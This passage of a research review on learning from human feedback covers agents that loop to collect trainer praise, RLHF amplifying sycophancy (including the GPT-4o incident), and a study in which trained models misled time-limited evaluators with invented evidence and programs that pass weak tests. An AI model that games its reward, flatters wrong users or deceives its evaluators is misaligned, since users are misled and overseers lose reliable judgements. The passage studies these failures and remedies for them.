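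All 19 trainers' agents ended with the worst possible score when the discount factor γ was 1, and 18 of the 19 did when it was 0.99. Many of the agents did well at first and got worse with practice. Yet for every trainer, the agent with γ = 1 collected more predicted praise per attempt than the agent with γ = 0. Knox and Stone watched five of the failing agents, and all five were going in circles.

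These trainers had taught agents that used only immediate reward, though, and might have given different feedback to an agent that planned ahead.

### Planning while the trainer watches

To test that, Knox and Stone built VI-TAMER, which combines TAMER's model of the trainer with *value iteration*, a standard method for working out how much future reward each state leads to. The agent knows in advance where each action will take it. During training it does the following:

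1. It shares each of the trainer's signals among recent actions and updates the model of approval, Ĥ(s, a), much as TAMER does.
2. Every 20 milliseconds, it goes through all the states and recalculates the value of each one, where s′ is the state that action a leads to and the maximum is over the available actions:

   V(s) ← max [ Ĥ(s, a) + γV(s′) ]

3. Every 800 milliseconds, it takes the action with the highest Ĥ(s, a) + γV(s′).

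Every state therefore gets about 40 updates between actions, and the agent nearly always takes the action that its current model predicts will earn the most praise. If the agent still fails at the task, maximising praise must be the wrong objective.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk taught a robot frog to find water in a maze of 30 squares, pressing one key for reward and another for punishment. The shortest route took 19 steps, and training stopped once the frog had reached the water five times or taken 300 steps. The analysis covers 42 people, each of whom trained an agent with one of five discount factors.

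The frog reached the water all five times for 10 of 10 trainers at a discount factor (γ) of 0, 7 of 8 at 0.7, 5 of 10 at 0.9 and 1 of 7 at 1. (Knox and Stone chart these rates, and these are the counts that fit their significance tests.) At each discount factor, the agents that never reached the water received a higher ratio of praise to criticism than all the others. The higher the discount factor, the less surplus praise it took to cause failure.

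The trainers' behaviour differed too. All of them gave more praise than criticism at γ = 0, and 5 of 8 did at 0.7, but most gave more criticism at 0.99 and 1. Even so, 35 of the 42 models of approval contained at least one positive circuit, including half of those from people who mostly criticised. (Knox and Stone, in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (2013), put the share of trainers who created circuits at 66.7% instead of 83.3%. That is probably a slip, because 66.7% is the share who gave more praise than criticism.)

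### Sending the agent back to the start

Circling earns more reward because reaching the goal ends the rewards. In the third experiment, as far as the agent could tell, stepping into the water no longer ended an attempt but led back to the start. Reinforcement learning researchers call this a *continuing* task, as opposed to an *episodic* one. If the corridor works this way, a robot that keeps finishing earns +1 at every step. Discounted at γ = 0.9, those rewards total 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, far more than the 3.61 from circling.

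If a trainer is equally generous about everything in a continuing task, the best policy stays the same, because adding a constant c to every reward adds c/(1 − γ) to the return of every policy. In an episodic task, the extra reward can change which policy is best, because a slower policy collects c more times before the episode ends, and a policy that never finishes collects it forever.

The results from 107 people fit this reasoning. The frog reached the water five times for 14 of 20 trainers at γ = 0.9 and for 19 of 23 at 0.99. It did so for 12 of 23 at γ = 1, a poor setting for endless tasks because returns can grow without limit. Results did not differ significantly among the lower discount factors, and agents that received a larger share of praise no longer did worse. Knox and Stone describe the agents with γ = 0.99 as the first to learn successfully from live human reward while giving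 real weight to the distant future.

Those agents had also learned more than a single route. Knox and Stone started each successful agent from ten different squares off the best path. Of the 19 agents with γ = 0.99, 18 found the water from every square. When an obstacle blocked the usual path just before the water, 9 of the 19 found another way round, compared with 1 of 14 at γ = 0.9, 1 of 12 at γ = 1, and none at discount factors below 0.9. The first test is less clear than the second because some agents may have seen more of the ten squares during training than others.

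### When the agent mainly updates nearby states

A computer can easily go through 30 states 40 times between actions. It can't do that for a large task, so most algorithms, including Q-learning, mainly update states close to the ones the agent visits. For the fourth experiment, Knox and Stone built a version of VI-TAMER with this limitation. It updated only the squares along possible routes of up to 40 steps from the frog's current square.

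With γ = 0.99 and a continuing task, the median agent took 250 steps to first reach the water, compared with 70 for ordinary VI-TAMER. Fewer updates probably don't explain the difference, because even four times as many would have extended the exhaustive part of the search by less than one step.

Knox and Stone suspect that praise was again the cause. The agent starts by valuing every square at 0. Praise raises the values of the squares around the frog above those of distant squares the agent has never updated, so the agent keeps returning to the squares it knows. As long as the frog stays away from the water, the trainer cannot praise it for getting close.

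Setting all values high at the start would make unknown squares attractive. In 2013, Knox and Stone ruled this out for complex tasks because the agent would explore for a long time against the trainer's wishes and seem unable to learn. A year later, they thought a milder version, which starts predictions at an estimate of the average reward, might work, but they had not tested it.

A continuing task did not clearly improve overall performance for agents with this limitation, but only 4 of 11 slipped back into worse behaviour after a perfect run, compared with 7 of 9 in the episodic version. The fifth experiment reused the 19 models from Mountain Car, with a continuing task and an algorithm that also favoured nearby states. Performance improved at every discount factor from 0.3 upwards, by as much as 153 steps per attempt at 0.99. It was still best at 0.7 and worsened steadily as the discount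 factor rose further.

The last experiment added a pit to the maze, closer to the start than the water. All 59 trainers had agents with γ = 0.99. The table shows how many of them got the frog to the water at least ten times in 450 steps, again using the counts that fit the published tests:

| Agent | Episodic task | Continuing task |
|---|---|---|
| Updates all states | 0 of 16 | 11 of 15 |
| Mainly updates nearby states | 4 of 14 | 7 of 14 |

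In the episodic task, the weaker planner did better, probably because it was worse at finding positive circuits. The difference between its two results could easily be due to chance.

### The same loops in other experiments

All this evidence comes from two researchers and two simple tasks. The main independent test is *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019). It shares some of its data with *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), so the two papers do not count as separate replications.

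In the first experiment, 39 people watched 24 virtual dogs take one step each on a grid of nine squares. The dogs were supposed to follow a path to a house and stay out of the garden. People responded on a scale from a mild electric shock (−1) to a few treats (+1), and 36 of the 39 gave feedback that contained a positive circuit, a loop of steps whose total reward is above zero. One loop, which went up the path and back through the garden, earned an average of +1.20. With 80 new people, the result was nearly the same whether the scale offered physical rewards and punishments (36 of 40) or only words (35 of 40).

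Yet these trainers' responses in the first experiment averaged −0.03, almost exactly neutral. A positive circuit needs only enough praise for a few good steps to outweigh the punishment for the steps that lead back to them. An agent's designer therefore can't rule out circuits by checking that a trainer's praise and criticism balance overall.

About 16 of the 39 trainers rewarded any step along the path, even one that led away from the house. This habit would also weaken the case for continuing tasks. If a step back in the corridor earns +1, pacing up and down earns as much as finishing repeatedly, unless the trainer gives an extra reward for arriving.

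Trainers praised a dog less as it improved. After two days of perfect behaviour, 37 trainers still gave the loop through the garden an average of +0.67. In a longer experiment with seven perfect days, 41 trainers gave it an average of +0.19, too small to distinguish from zero. This result comes closest to a failed replication, but trainers still rewarded the individual steps, and the experiment didn't test other loops.

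Ho and colleagues then had people train agents that really learned, in three studies of 180 people each. Four of the six algorithms maximised reward, and the other two treated feedback as a label marking an action as right or wrong. People taught all six to stay on the path, but could reliably teach the complete task only to the two that treated feedback as a label. The others tended to go back and forth collecting praise. Among the reward maximisers, those that were better at finding reward generally learned the task less well.

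The trainers did not reduce their praise for steps along the way in response, and in one study they gave slightly more of it to the algorithms that planned ahead, which were the best at exploiting it. This seems to conflict with the maze experiment, where people criticised more at high discount factors. But those agents also behaved worse, so their trainers may have been reacting to more mistakes without changing how they judged any particular action.

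### Encouragement, or criticism that seems useless

Thomaz and colleagues suggested that people praise so much either to encourage the agent or because criticism seems to have no effect. In Knox and Stone's Tetris data, eight people trained agents that cleared fewer than ten lines a game, and all eight gave more praise than criticism. The agents' results were too poor to explain this. The trainers may have been encouraging them, but even a poor player makes some sensible moves that deserve praise.

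The idea that people stop criticising when it seems to have no effect fits Sophie better than TAMER. A TAMER agent visibly responds to criticism by trying something else, yet its trainers still gave overwhelmingly positive feedback. But the apparent effect of a signal seems to influence some people. One trainer in the maze experiment, whose agent had a discount factor of 0.9, said the robot responded little to the reward key and only punishment worked.

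Feedback in the first dog experiment was neutral on average, which suggests that people are not generally reluctant to punish, even when the scale includes electric shocks. However, the participants were judging single steps by unfamiliar dogs, so they had little reason to keep a learner motivated. This fits the idea that trainers in other experiments praised more than they criticised because they wanted to encourage the learner, but no experiment has yet varied the need for encouragement and the response to criticism separately.

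Neither explanation is needed to account for the circuits. If people use feedback to tell the learner which actions are right, they have no reason to add up the rewards along a loop. *Punishment is organized around principles of communicative inference* found that people expect a harmless punishment that gets a message across to work as well as a harmful one. On that view, a trainer who gives −0.5 for a step back has already clearly marked the step as wrong, even though the penalty is too small to cancel the next +1.

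### Ways to break the loop

A low discount factor is the easiest remedy, and Knox and Stone recommend immediate reward alone for present applications. But the trainer then has to judge every part of the behaviour, because the agent can't work backwards from a goal. The agent also has no plan to fall back on when its usual route is blocked. Hiding the end of each attempt from the agent makes the task continuing and preserves the agent's ability to plan, but so far this has worked well only where the agent can update every state.

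The designer could instead subtract a constant from every reward, but in an episodic task the right amount depends on the trainer. In the corridor, subtracting 0.25 is just enough to remove the net reward for circling at γ = 1. If the designer subtracts 2 to be safe, every step has a negative reward. Three steps to the goal then total −3, while one step back into a pit gives −2.5, so the agent gets the highest return by stepping into the pit. Knox and Stone reject all-negative rewards because they encourage the agent to end the task even when the ending is a bad one.

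Treating feedback as a label avoids the problem because an agent cannot accumulate labels. Policy shaping works this way, and so did the two successful algorithms in the dog experiments. Such an agent can still reason about goals. One of the two algorithms initially treated all 2,592 possible policies as equally likely, while the other considered only the 398 that would be best for some assignment of rewards (+1, 0 or −1) to the squares. The second was slower in the first two studies because it began by treating the path squares as rewarding in themselves, but it also learned the task.

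The trainer could instead learn to give the feedback a reward maximiser needs. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, a program taught all six algorithms by rewarding only arrival at the house and punishing steps into the garden or back along the path. Human trainers had ten rounds of practice and were promised a bonus if the dog did well, but they kept rewarding the steps in between. Nobody told them about the loop, so the experiment did not test whether a short explanation would have been enough.

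## How trainers' preconceptions and blind spots shape the agent

A trainer who balances praise and criticism well can still teach the wrong thing. Someone who spends every evening in the living room will praise a learning thermostat for keeping that room at 70°F and never notice that the bedroom is at 80°F. Someone who wrongly believes that frequent switching ruins a heater will criticise a good policy that switches the heater often. These errors don't average out as random slips would, because the trainer keeps repeating them.

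Bignold and colleagues point out in *An Evaluation Methodology for Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Simulated Users* that testing trainers beforehand can reduce some of the differences between them, but that cognitive bias is hard to identify.

### The best cleaner was not the best teacher

Cruz, Magg and colleagues (2018), in *Improving interactive reinforcement learning*, studied blind spots in artificial trainers, whose knowledge they could inspect. A simulated robot had to wipe both halves of a table with a sponge, moving a cup out of the way. The robot had seven actions, and the task had 53 states. Finishing earned a reward of +1. A fatal mistake, such as grabbing the cup while already holding the sponge, earned −1 and ended the attempt, and every other step earned −0.01. The robot could finish by a short route through 23 states or a long one through 31.

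A hundred robots first learned the task alone, over 3,000 attempts each. Some settled on one route, while others kept using both. The researchers picked one robot of each type:

| Robot | Usual route | Average reward per attempt | Standard deviation of visits per state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist A | Short | 0.111 | 1,571 |
| Specialist B | Long | −0.178 | 1,629 |
| Polymath | Both | −0.004 | 948 |

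The last column measures how unevenly each robot spread its visits over the 53 states. Specialist A earned the most reward, but it never entered some states and had not learned what to do in them.

Specialist A and the polymath then taught new robots, giving action advice on 25% of steps. Specialist A's pupils improved faster than robots that learned alone, but after about 400 attempts they earned only slightly more reward. The polymath's pupils learned faster still and ended with more reward. They also varied less in how often they visited each state, probably because their trainer could guide them wherever they went. Specialist A's pupils had to learn on their own when they left the short route.

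Cruz and colleagues suggest picking the trainer that spreads its visits most evenly across states. This rule could fail, because a robot that wandered at random would also visit states evenly but know very little. The comparison also used only one robot of each type, so the polymath may have been a better teacher for some other reason.

Another of their experiments helps explain why a small blind spot can do so much harm. With advice on 25% of steps, pupils did nearly as well at 95% accuracy as with perfect advice, but at 80% they did about as well as robots that learned alone. At 75% accuracy, giving advice more often tended to lower the reward slightly. If a fifth of a trainer's advice concerned unfamiliar states, and the trainer guessed among the seven actions there but was always right elsewhere, its accuracy would be 0.8 + 0.2/7, or about 83%, barely above the 80% at which advice stopped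 helping. Mistakes do unusual harm in this task, though, because one wrong action can end an attempt.

This study had no human participants, but human experts may well have similar gaps. An experienced driver, for example, rarely skids and so may have little useful advice for a beginner who skids often.

### How a 60% preference becomes a 98% habit

Bad advice about a few states mostly harms the agent's behavior in those states, but a slight bias in people's comparisons can affect its behavior much more widely because training amplifies the bias.

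Suppose raters compare two equally good answers to a question, one that agrees with the user and one that doesn't, and choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between the two answers' rewards is

ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.405

A language model that simply maximised this reward would always agree, however small the gap. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the model's earlier behaviour. If π₀(y) is the old probability of answer y and π(y) is the new one, training maximises

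average reward − β × Σ π(y) ln [ π(y) / π₀(y) ]

The sum is the *KL divergence*, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another, and β sets the size of the penalty. The best policy has a simple form:

π(y) is proportional to π₀(y) × exp( r(y) / β )

where r(y) is the reward for answer y. Training therefore multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.405/β). With β = 0.1, that is about 58, so a model that used to agree half the time now agrees 98% of the time.

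| Penalty β | Agreement after training, if 50% before | Agreement after training, if 5% before |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 29% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 75% |

At β = 1, a model that starts at 50% ends up matching the raters' proportions. With a smaller penalty, its proportions become more extreme than theirs.

This calculation assumes that the reward model has learned the gap exactly, that training reaches the best possible policy, and that the answers differ in nothing else the raters care about. Real training does not fully meet the first two assumptions. The third matters most, because raters also like true answers. If they chose the correction 60% of the time despite also liking agreement, then by the same calculation the policy would give the correction 98% of the time.

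In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove that mild optimisation in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) increases sycophancy, meaning agreement with users who are wrong, if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than corrections. Agreeing answers can win most comparisons and still have a lower average reward. For example, if they win 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten but only 1% of the time in the tenth, they win 54% of comparisons overall, yet their average reward is about 0.09 lower. Under stronger optimisation, a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can increase sycophancy even when the average reward for agreeing is lower.

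To see how common the problem is, they took factual questions, added a user's mistaken belief to each, and had a model write 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections per question. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Generating more answers and keeping the one with the highest score made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the others, so the effect of a single reward model can vary by subject.

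### Do raters really prefer agreement?

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found sycophancy in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user questioned a correct answer with "Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake 98% of the time.

To look for a cause, they took 15,000 comparisons in which crowdworkers had picked the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 described each pair in terms of 23 features, and a statistical model used these to predict which answer the workers picked. Whether an answer matched the user's views was among the best predictors. Truthful answers were also more likely to be picked, and no single feature changed the chance by more than about six percentage points. Under the assumptions above, however, if workers picked one kind of answer 56% of the time instead of 50%, the trained agent would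 give that kind 92% of the time.

In another experiment, crowdworkers compared an answer that explained a user's misconception with a persuasive answer that endorsed it. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot. The crowdworkers could not look anything up, and they did not hold the misconceptions themselves, so the persuasive answers weren't flattering them. Some of the apparent preference for agreement may therefore come from difficulty telling which answer is right.

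More recent evidence suggests that the preference is weaker and less general than this work implied. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three collections of human comparisons. In HH-RLHF, the source of Sharma and colleagues' comparisons, crowdworkers played the part of users. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public vote on answers to their own questions. Community Alignment drew its raters from five countries. The last column, calculated from the others, leaves out ties:

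| Collection | Preferred answer agreed more | Equal | Preferred answer agreed less | Agreed more, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

Two of the collections come very close to the 60% in the example, but the example assumed equally good answers. Here the user was often right, which made agreement the better answer. Agreement is a concern when the user was wrong. For mistaken claims about morality or relationships, the preferred answer was more often the one that agreed more with the user, by 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 points in HH-RLHF. In Community Alignment, it was more often the one that agreed less, by 2.3 points.

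The high figure for Chatbot Arena fits a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues. They suspect that sycophancy is worse when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers, because a rater who holds the question's mistaken belief will mark down an answer that corrects it. The three collections also differ in their questions, instructions and models, so comparing them does not properly test the conjecture.

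### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Users' ratings of answers to their own questions contributed to the best-known case of sycophancy. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Within days, users reported that the updated model praised trivial messages extravagantly and encouraged dangerous decisions. In one widely shared example, it congratulated someone on stopping prescribed psychiatric medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

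OpenAI published its own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI concluded that the main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check", had lost some of its influence. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had not tested adequately for sycophancy and had released the update despite some testers' misgivings.

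A small change in the weights given to different reward signals can make flattering answers more common than honest ones, even if no user or rater changes their mind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main signal scores an honest answer 0.3 higher than a flattering one, while users' ratings score the flattering one 0.4 higher. Raising the weight on users' ratings from half to full turns a 0.1 lead for the honest answer into a 0.1 lead for the flattering one. With β = 0.1 and both answers equally likely beforehand, the share of flattering answers rises from 27% to 73%.

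OpenAI's explanation is plausible, and the company was in the best position to find the cause, but the explanation is an account of one failed update, not a controlled experiment on the effect of user ratings.

### Confident answers get less scrutiny

People also tend to favor answers that sound sure. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), models answered the same kinds of request in an assertive or a cautious tone, and crowdworkers marked the errors. The researchers checked a sample themselves to estimate the true error rates. Crowdworkers missed some factual errors overall, with more missed in assertive answers and fewer in cautious ones.

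Other crowdworkers rated the answers' overall quality, and their ratings correlated at 0.68 with how assertive the answers sounded. That alone doesn't prove bias, since a confident tone may be justified when an answer is good. The missed errors are better evidence, although the researchers who checked for them were testing a hypothesis, which could have influenced their judgments.

A bad overall impression of an answer also seems to affect how people judge its details. When Hosking and colleagues mixed in answers to a different question, crowdworkers marked more factual errors in them, even though being off topic does not make a statement false.

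It is much less certain that such ratings make models more assertive. Llama 2, which Meta trained on a large amount of human preference data, sounded more assertive than other models of the same rated quality. But the models also differed in many other ways, and Hosking and colleagues call their evidence preliminary.

Later work suggests that this kind of trust is hard to correct. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which people judged the answers of an AI system they knew was usually, but not always, right. Giving them meaningful help was difficult. Once people have seen a plausible answer from a usually reliable source, further arguments may only give them more reasons to accept it.

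### Training against a judge who cannot check

Raters often have to judge work without the time or information to check it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training makes a model better at getting mistakes past such raters. They trained small language models to answer questions about stories and to write programs. People judged answers and programs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. Raters had three minutes to check an answer against a story of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), or ten minutes to check a program.

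Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but it made their mistakes harder to catch:

| Task and source of reward | Wrong judgements, before → after | Wrong answers approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, model of people's judgements on this task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, model of general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

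In the first row, evaluators did worse than chance. The trained models backed their wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments. Their programs were harder to read, and even incorrect programs could pass all the tests an evaluator wrote. This was because the researchers had rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests available, to imitate evaluators in a pilot study, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

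Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later examined the code and found serious problems. The reward models for the story task never received the story, so they had no way to check the arguments they scored. The language model received only the beginning of the story, which in 86–88% of cases was not enough to determine the answer. Because it could not learn to answer correctly, training could mainly make its writing more persuasive.

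Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% when Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer language model and the full stories. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain came from restoring the missing text. They did not repeat the human evaluation or rerun the other two settings, though they found that the set-up had also truncated about a third of the programming problems.

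According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen's team considered the limited information realistic, since human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole story either. This is partly right, because many real raters do judge work they can't check. But the earlier judges had other help, and a developer would normally make sure that the model itself could read the text. The study is therefore good evidence of what can happen when nobody involved in training can see the facts, but weak evidence that ordinary training on human feedback has effects this large.

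### How much of this comes from the trainers

Raters' preferences are only one possible source of these habits. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic before its reinforcement learning began, so earlier training on human-written text and example answers had probably contributed. Some kinds of sycophancy increased during reinforcement learning. But when they used the same reward model to choose the best of up to 32 answers from another model, two of the three kinds they measured became less common. If raters' bias were the only cause, the reward model should have made all three more common.

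Reward models also make their own errors. Claude 2's reward model, which was trained on both human and AI judgements, scored persuasive sycophantic answers above bare corrections for 95% of misconceptions. Corrections that included an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic answers, and even for the hardest misconceptions they scored lower only 45% of the time. The reward model may therefore have been responding mostly to detail, which the bare corrections lacked.

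Some sycophancy depends on what a trained model reads just before it answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of the user, followed by a message designed to invite unwarranted agreement. The profile raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 to 21.4 points across models. Each model had the same training with and without the profile, so rater bias can't be the immediate cause of the increase, although past training may explain why models react to profiles this way. Instructions written for AI judges can also encourage agreement.

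The evidence supports the view that raters contribute to unwarranted agreement in models, but it isn't enough to estimate how much. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined human comparisons without training a model on them, while Shapira and colleagues tested existing reward models. To measure the raters' contribution directly, researchers could train the same model twice on the same pairs of answers, once with the original labels and once with the preference for unwarranted agreement removed from them. The raters' contribution would be the difference in unwarranted agreement between the two models.

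### Whose preferences the agent learns

Raters' preferences differ, so the result also depends on who the raters are. Suppose a company recruits 80% of its raters from a country where people choose the blunter of two answers 70% of the time, and 20% from a country where people choose it 20% of the time. The blunt answer then wins 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 60% of comparisons. If the model was equally likely to give either answer before training and β = 0.1, it gives the blunt one 98% of the time afterward. If the company instead recruits equally from both countries, the blunt answer wins 45% of comparisons, and the trained model gives it only 12% of the time.

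A more balanced panel can therefore reverse the model's behaviour, but the model needs information about each user to satisfy both groups. User profiles would let it adjust its tone, but the same sort of information made models agree more with users who were wrong. Ideally, the model would correct users' mistakes regardless of their profiles and use the profiles only to decide how to phrase the correction.

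The raters in Community Alignment, who came from five countries, showed almost no overall preference for agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore suggest that representative panels may help. The idea is reasonable, but these raters also saw different answers under different instructions. A better test would give the same pairs of answers to a narrow panel and a broad one.

Developers often publish too little for outsiders to judge how divided a panel of raters was. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) cites a review which found that most major papers on RLHF did not report agreement between raters. Even high agreement would not rule out bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that raters who work under the same conditions may share the same bias, which a quality check that looks for disagreement will miss. Adding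 more raters from the same pool would not solve this problem.

### What might reduce the bias

Better training for raters may help, but a short course and a bonus are not enough when the task is too hard for the time allowed. Hosking and colleagues think that precise instructions, several examples and a knowledgeable group of raters could partly prevent first impressions from affecting their judgement of details, but they did not test this. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had practised on examples and earned more for correct judgements, but they made more mistakes on the trained model's programs, despite spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds on average, compared with 540).

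Another option is to give raters an AI assistant. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes the results as promising but mixed. CriticGPT, an AI system that looks for errors in other models' work, did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than the system alone. Debates between AI systems have helped human judges only when the debaters had information the judge lacked. Giving the judge the missing facts may be more effective where it is possible, as it seems to have been in Chandna and colleagues' experiment.

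Developers can also correct the reward model. Sharma and colleagues tried a method that takes very little work. Before the reward model scored an answer, they inserted a user request for truthful answers and the assistant's promise to provide them. Answers chosen this way were consistently less sycophantic than those chosen by the unmodified reward model.

They also used a deliberately difficult test to measure how much a better judge could reduce sycophancy. They told a model to be sycophantic, generated 4,096 answers to each of the hardest misconceptions, and kept the one with the highest score. With the ordinary reward model, about 75% of the chosen answers were sycophantic. A perfect judge would have reduced that to about 25%, but not to zero, because the model never produced a truthful answer for some misconceptions.

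Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a fixed amount from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. They prove that the right amount stops training from increasing sycophancy while changing the trained model as little as possible. In the 60% example, subtracting 0.405 cancels the raters' preference and leaves the model at 50:50. They did not train a model this way, but they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy when a program chose among several answers.

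If the program that applies the penalty classifies a user's correct belief as false, the penalty discourages an answer that deserved its reward. To avoid this, the program has to recognise false beliefs more reliably than the raters did, including the difficult ones they missed because the answers were persuasive.

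## Simulated and AI trainers as substitutes

A program can also replace the human trainer entirely. A *simulated trainer* gives feedback with known faults, ideally the same mistakes people make, so that researchers can test a learning algorithm before recruiting people. An *AI trainer* provides the feedback used to train the final agent and should avoid those mistakes. It is usually a large language model or a vision-language model, which also handles images.

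### Building a simulated trainer

Testing an algorithm on people is slow, and people change during the test. Someone who trains ten agents in a row gets better at it or gets bored, and so trains the tenth agent differently from the first. A researcher can reset a simulated trainer after every run. The 36 simulated trainers in Mountain Car taught 3,600 agents in all, which would have taken 900 hours if a person had spent 15 minutes on each.

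In *An Evaluation Methodology for Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Simulated Users*, Bignold and colleagues describe three kinds of model:

- A *probabilistic* model copies frequencies observed in people. If people advised "left" in 40% of cases, so does the program.
- A *heuristic* model follows fixed rules, such as "agree with any push in the direction the car is already moving".
- A *stochastic* model draws its behaviour from a random process that fluctuates over time, usually within limits. This could suit a trainer whose attention wanders.

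Designers can combine them. The 36 trainers followed the rule about the car's direction, with random errors and silences on top. Other faults need only small additions:

| Fault | How to simulate it |
|---|---|
| Concept drift | Change the relative importance of two goals during training |
| Reward bias | Tilt the probabilities towards praise or criticism |
| Limited knowledge | Let the trainer comment only on part of the task |
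| Cognitive bias | Use a partly trained agent as the trainer, or raise its estimates for a favourite route |
| Latency | Delay each signal with a set probability |

Bignold and colleagues also borrow three tests of a simulated trainer's quality from research on spoken dialogue systems. *Consistency* means the simulated trainer never does anything the intended trainer would not do. *Completeness* means it can do everything the intended trainer might do. *Variation* means it sometimes behaves unusually, as real people do, instead of always repeating the average behavior.

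A program can play perfectly and still be a worse trainer than a person. Yu and colleagues had people and a program that had learned Pac-Man by Q-learning separately advise new agents early in their training. The agents advised by people did better, even though people make mistakes and the program never departed from its winning policy. The program gave negative feedback on every action outside that policy, whereas people sometimes approved of moving towards a ghost to reach food sooner. The program's feedback was therefore inconsistent, because it penalised moves that a person would have accepted, and incomplete, because it never rewarded another good strategy.

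### What these tests cannot show

A simulated trainer needs at least a partial solution to the task before it can judge an agent's behaviour. Mountain Car suits simulated trainers because one rule solves it. But engineers mostly want human trainers for tasks that nobody can write a rule for, and a simulation can't show how well people would recognise good behaviour on those tasks.

Real trainers' faults also tend to occur together, while designers of simulated trainers usually set each fault separately. Suppose half the states in a task are easy and half are hard. A trainer comments on 90% of actions in the easy states, always correctly, and on 10% in the hard states, where 60% of the comments are correct. Overall, the trainer comments on 50% of actions, and 96% of the comments are correct. A simulated trainer set to those two averages would comment on half of the actions in the hard states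 and be right 96% of the time.

If the agent adds feedback to its reward, the earlier formula, 2L(2C − 1), gives the average gap this creates between right and wrong actions. In the hard states, the gap is 0.92 with the simulated trainer and 0.04 with the real trainer. An algorithm could therefore pass the simulated test easily but learn almost nothing from the real trainer in the states where it most needs help.

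Human trainers also react to the agent. *Newtonian Action Advice* (2018), which tested an advice-taking algorithm with both simulated and human trainers, points out that a simulated trainer never gets frustrated with an agent or confused by its actions. A simulated test therefore won't show that a method irritates people unless the designer already knew this and programmed the irritation in.

### The same algorithm with people and with programs

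Several researchers have run the same algorithm with human and simulated trainers. Christiano and colleagues compared 700 human answers on simulated robot tasks with answers from a program that used the task's true reward. The human answers ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient, except on a task with a four-legged robot called Ant. There the human answers were better, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. The researchers did only one run per task with human feedback, and one researcher gave the feedback for two of the tasks.

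*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) found similar results with both kinds of trainer in most games. Agents with human feedback did better in Beamrider and clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. Both the gains and most of the losses seem to have the same cause, which is that people reward what looks like progress. This helps when they are right about what leads to a high score and misleads the reward model when they are wrong. A program that adds up the true reward does neither. (Montezuma's Revenge is also unusually sensitive to wrong labels.)

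In *MENTOR* (2024), human and scripted labels disagreed in 10% to 20% of cases, but agents learned at a similar speed from either. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Feedback in a Human-Robot Environment* (2020) compared robot agents taught by eleven people with agents taught by an artificial trainer and found no significant difference in reward (p = 0.40), though with so few people it could have missed a moderate one. The eleven people taught in different ways at first, but their agents ended up behaving similarly.

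The choice of trainer can also change how algorithms compare. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) tested three methods. Two performed about equally well with scripted and human labels, but the third did much worse with scripted labels, so testing it only with a scripted trainer would have underrated it. The third method used the same preference model as one of the other two and differed from that method only in the algorithm that learned from the model.

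*Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (2025) compared a program that advised on 20% of states with one person who advised on 10%. The researchers set the advice's level of uncertainty. With no uncertainty, agents earned a total reward of 9,915 with the program's advice and 9,768 with the person's, compared with 698 without advice. With uncertainty at 0.4, they earned 5,216 with the program's advice and 6,121 with the person's. The two advisers covered different states, so these figures don't isolate the effect of using a human adviser, but they show that a person's advice can be useful with half the coverage.

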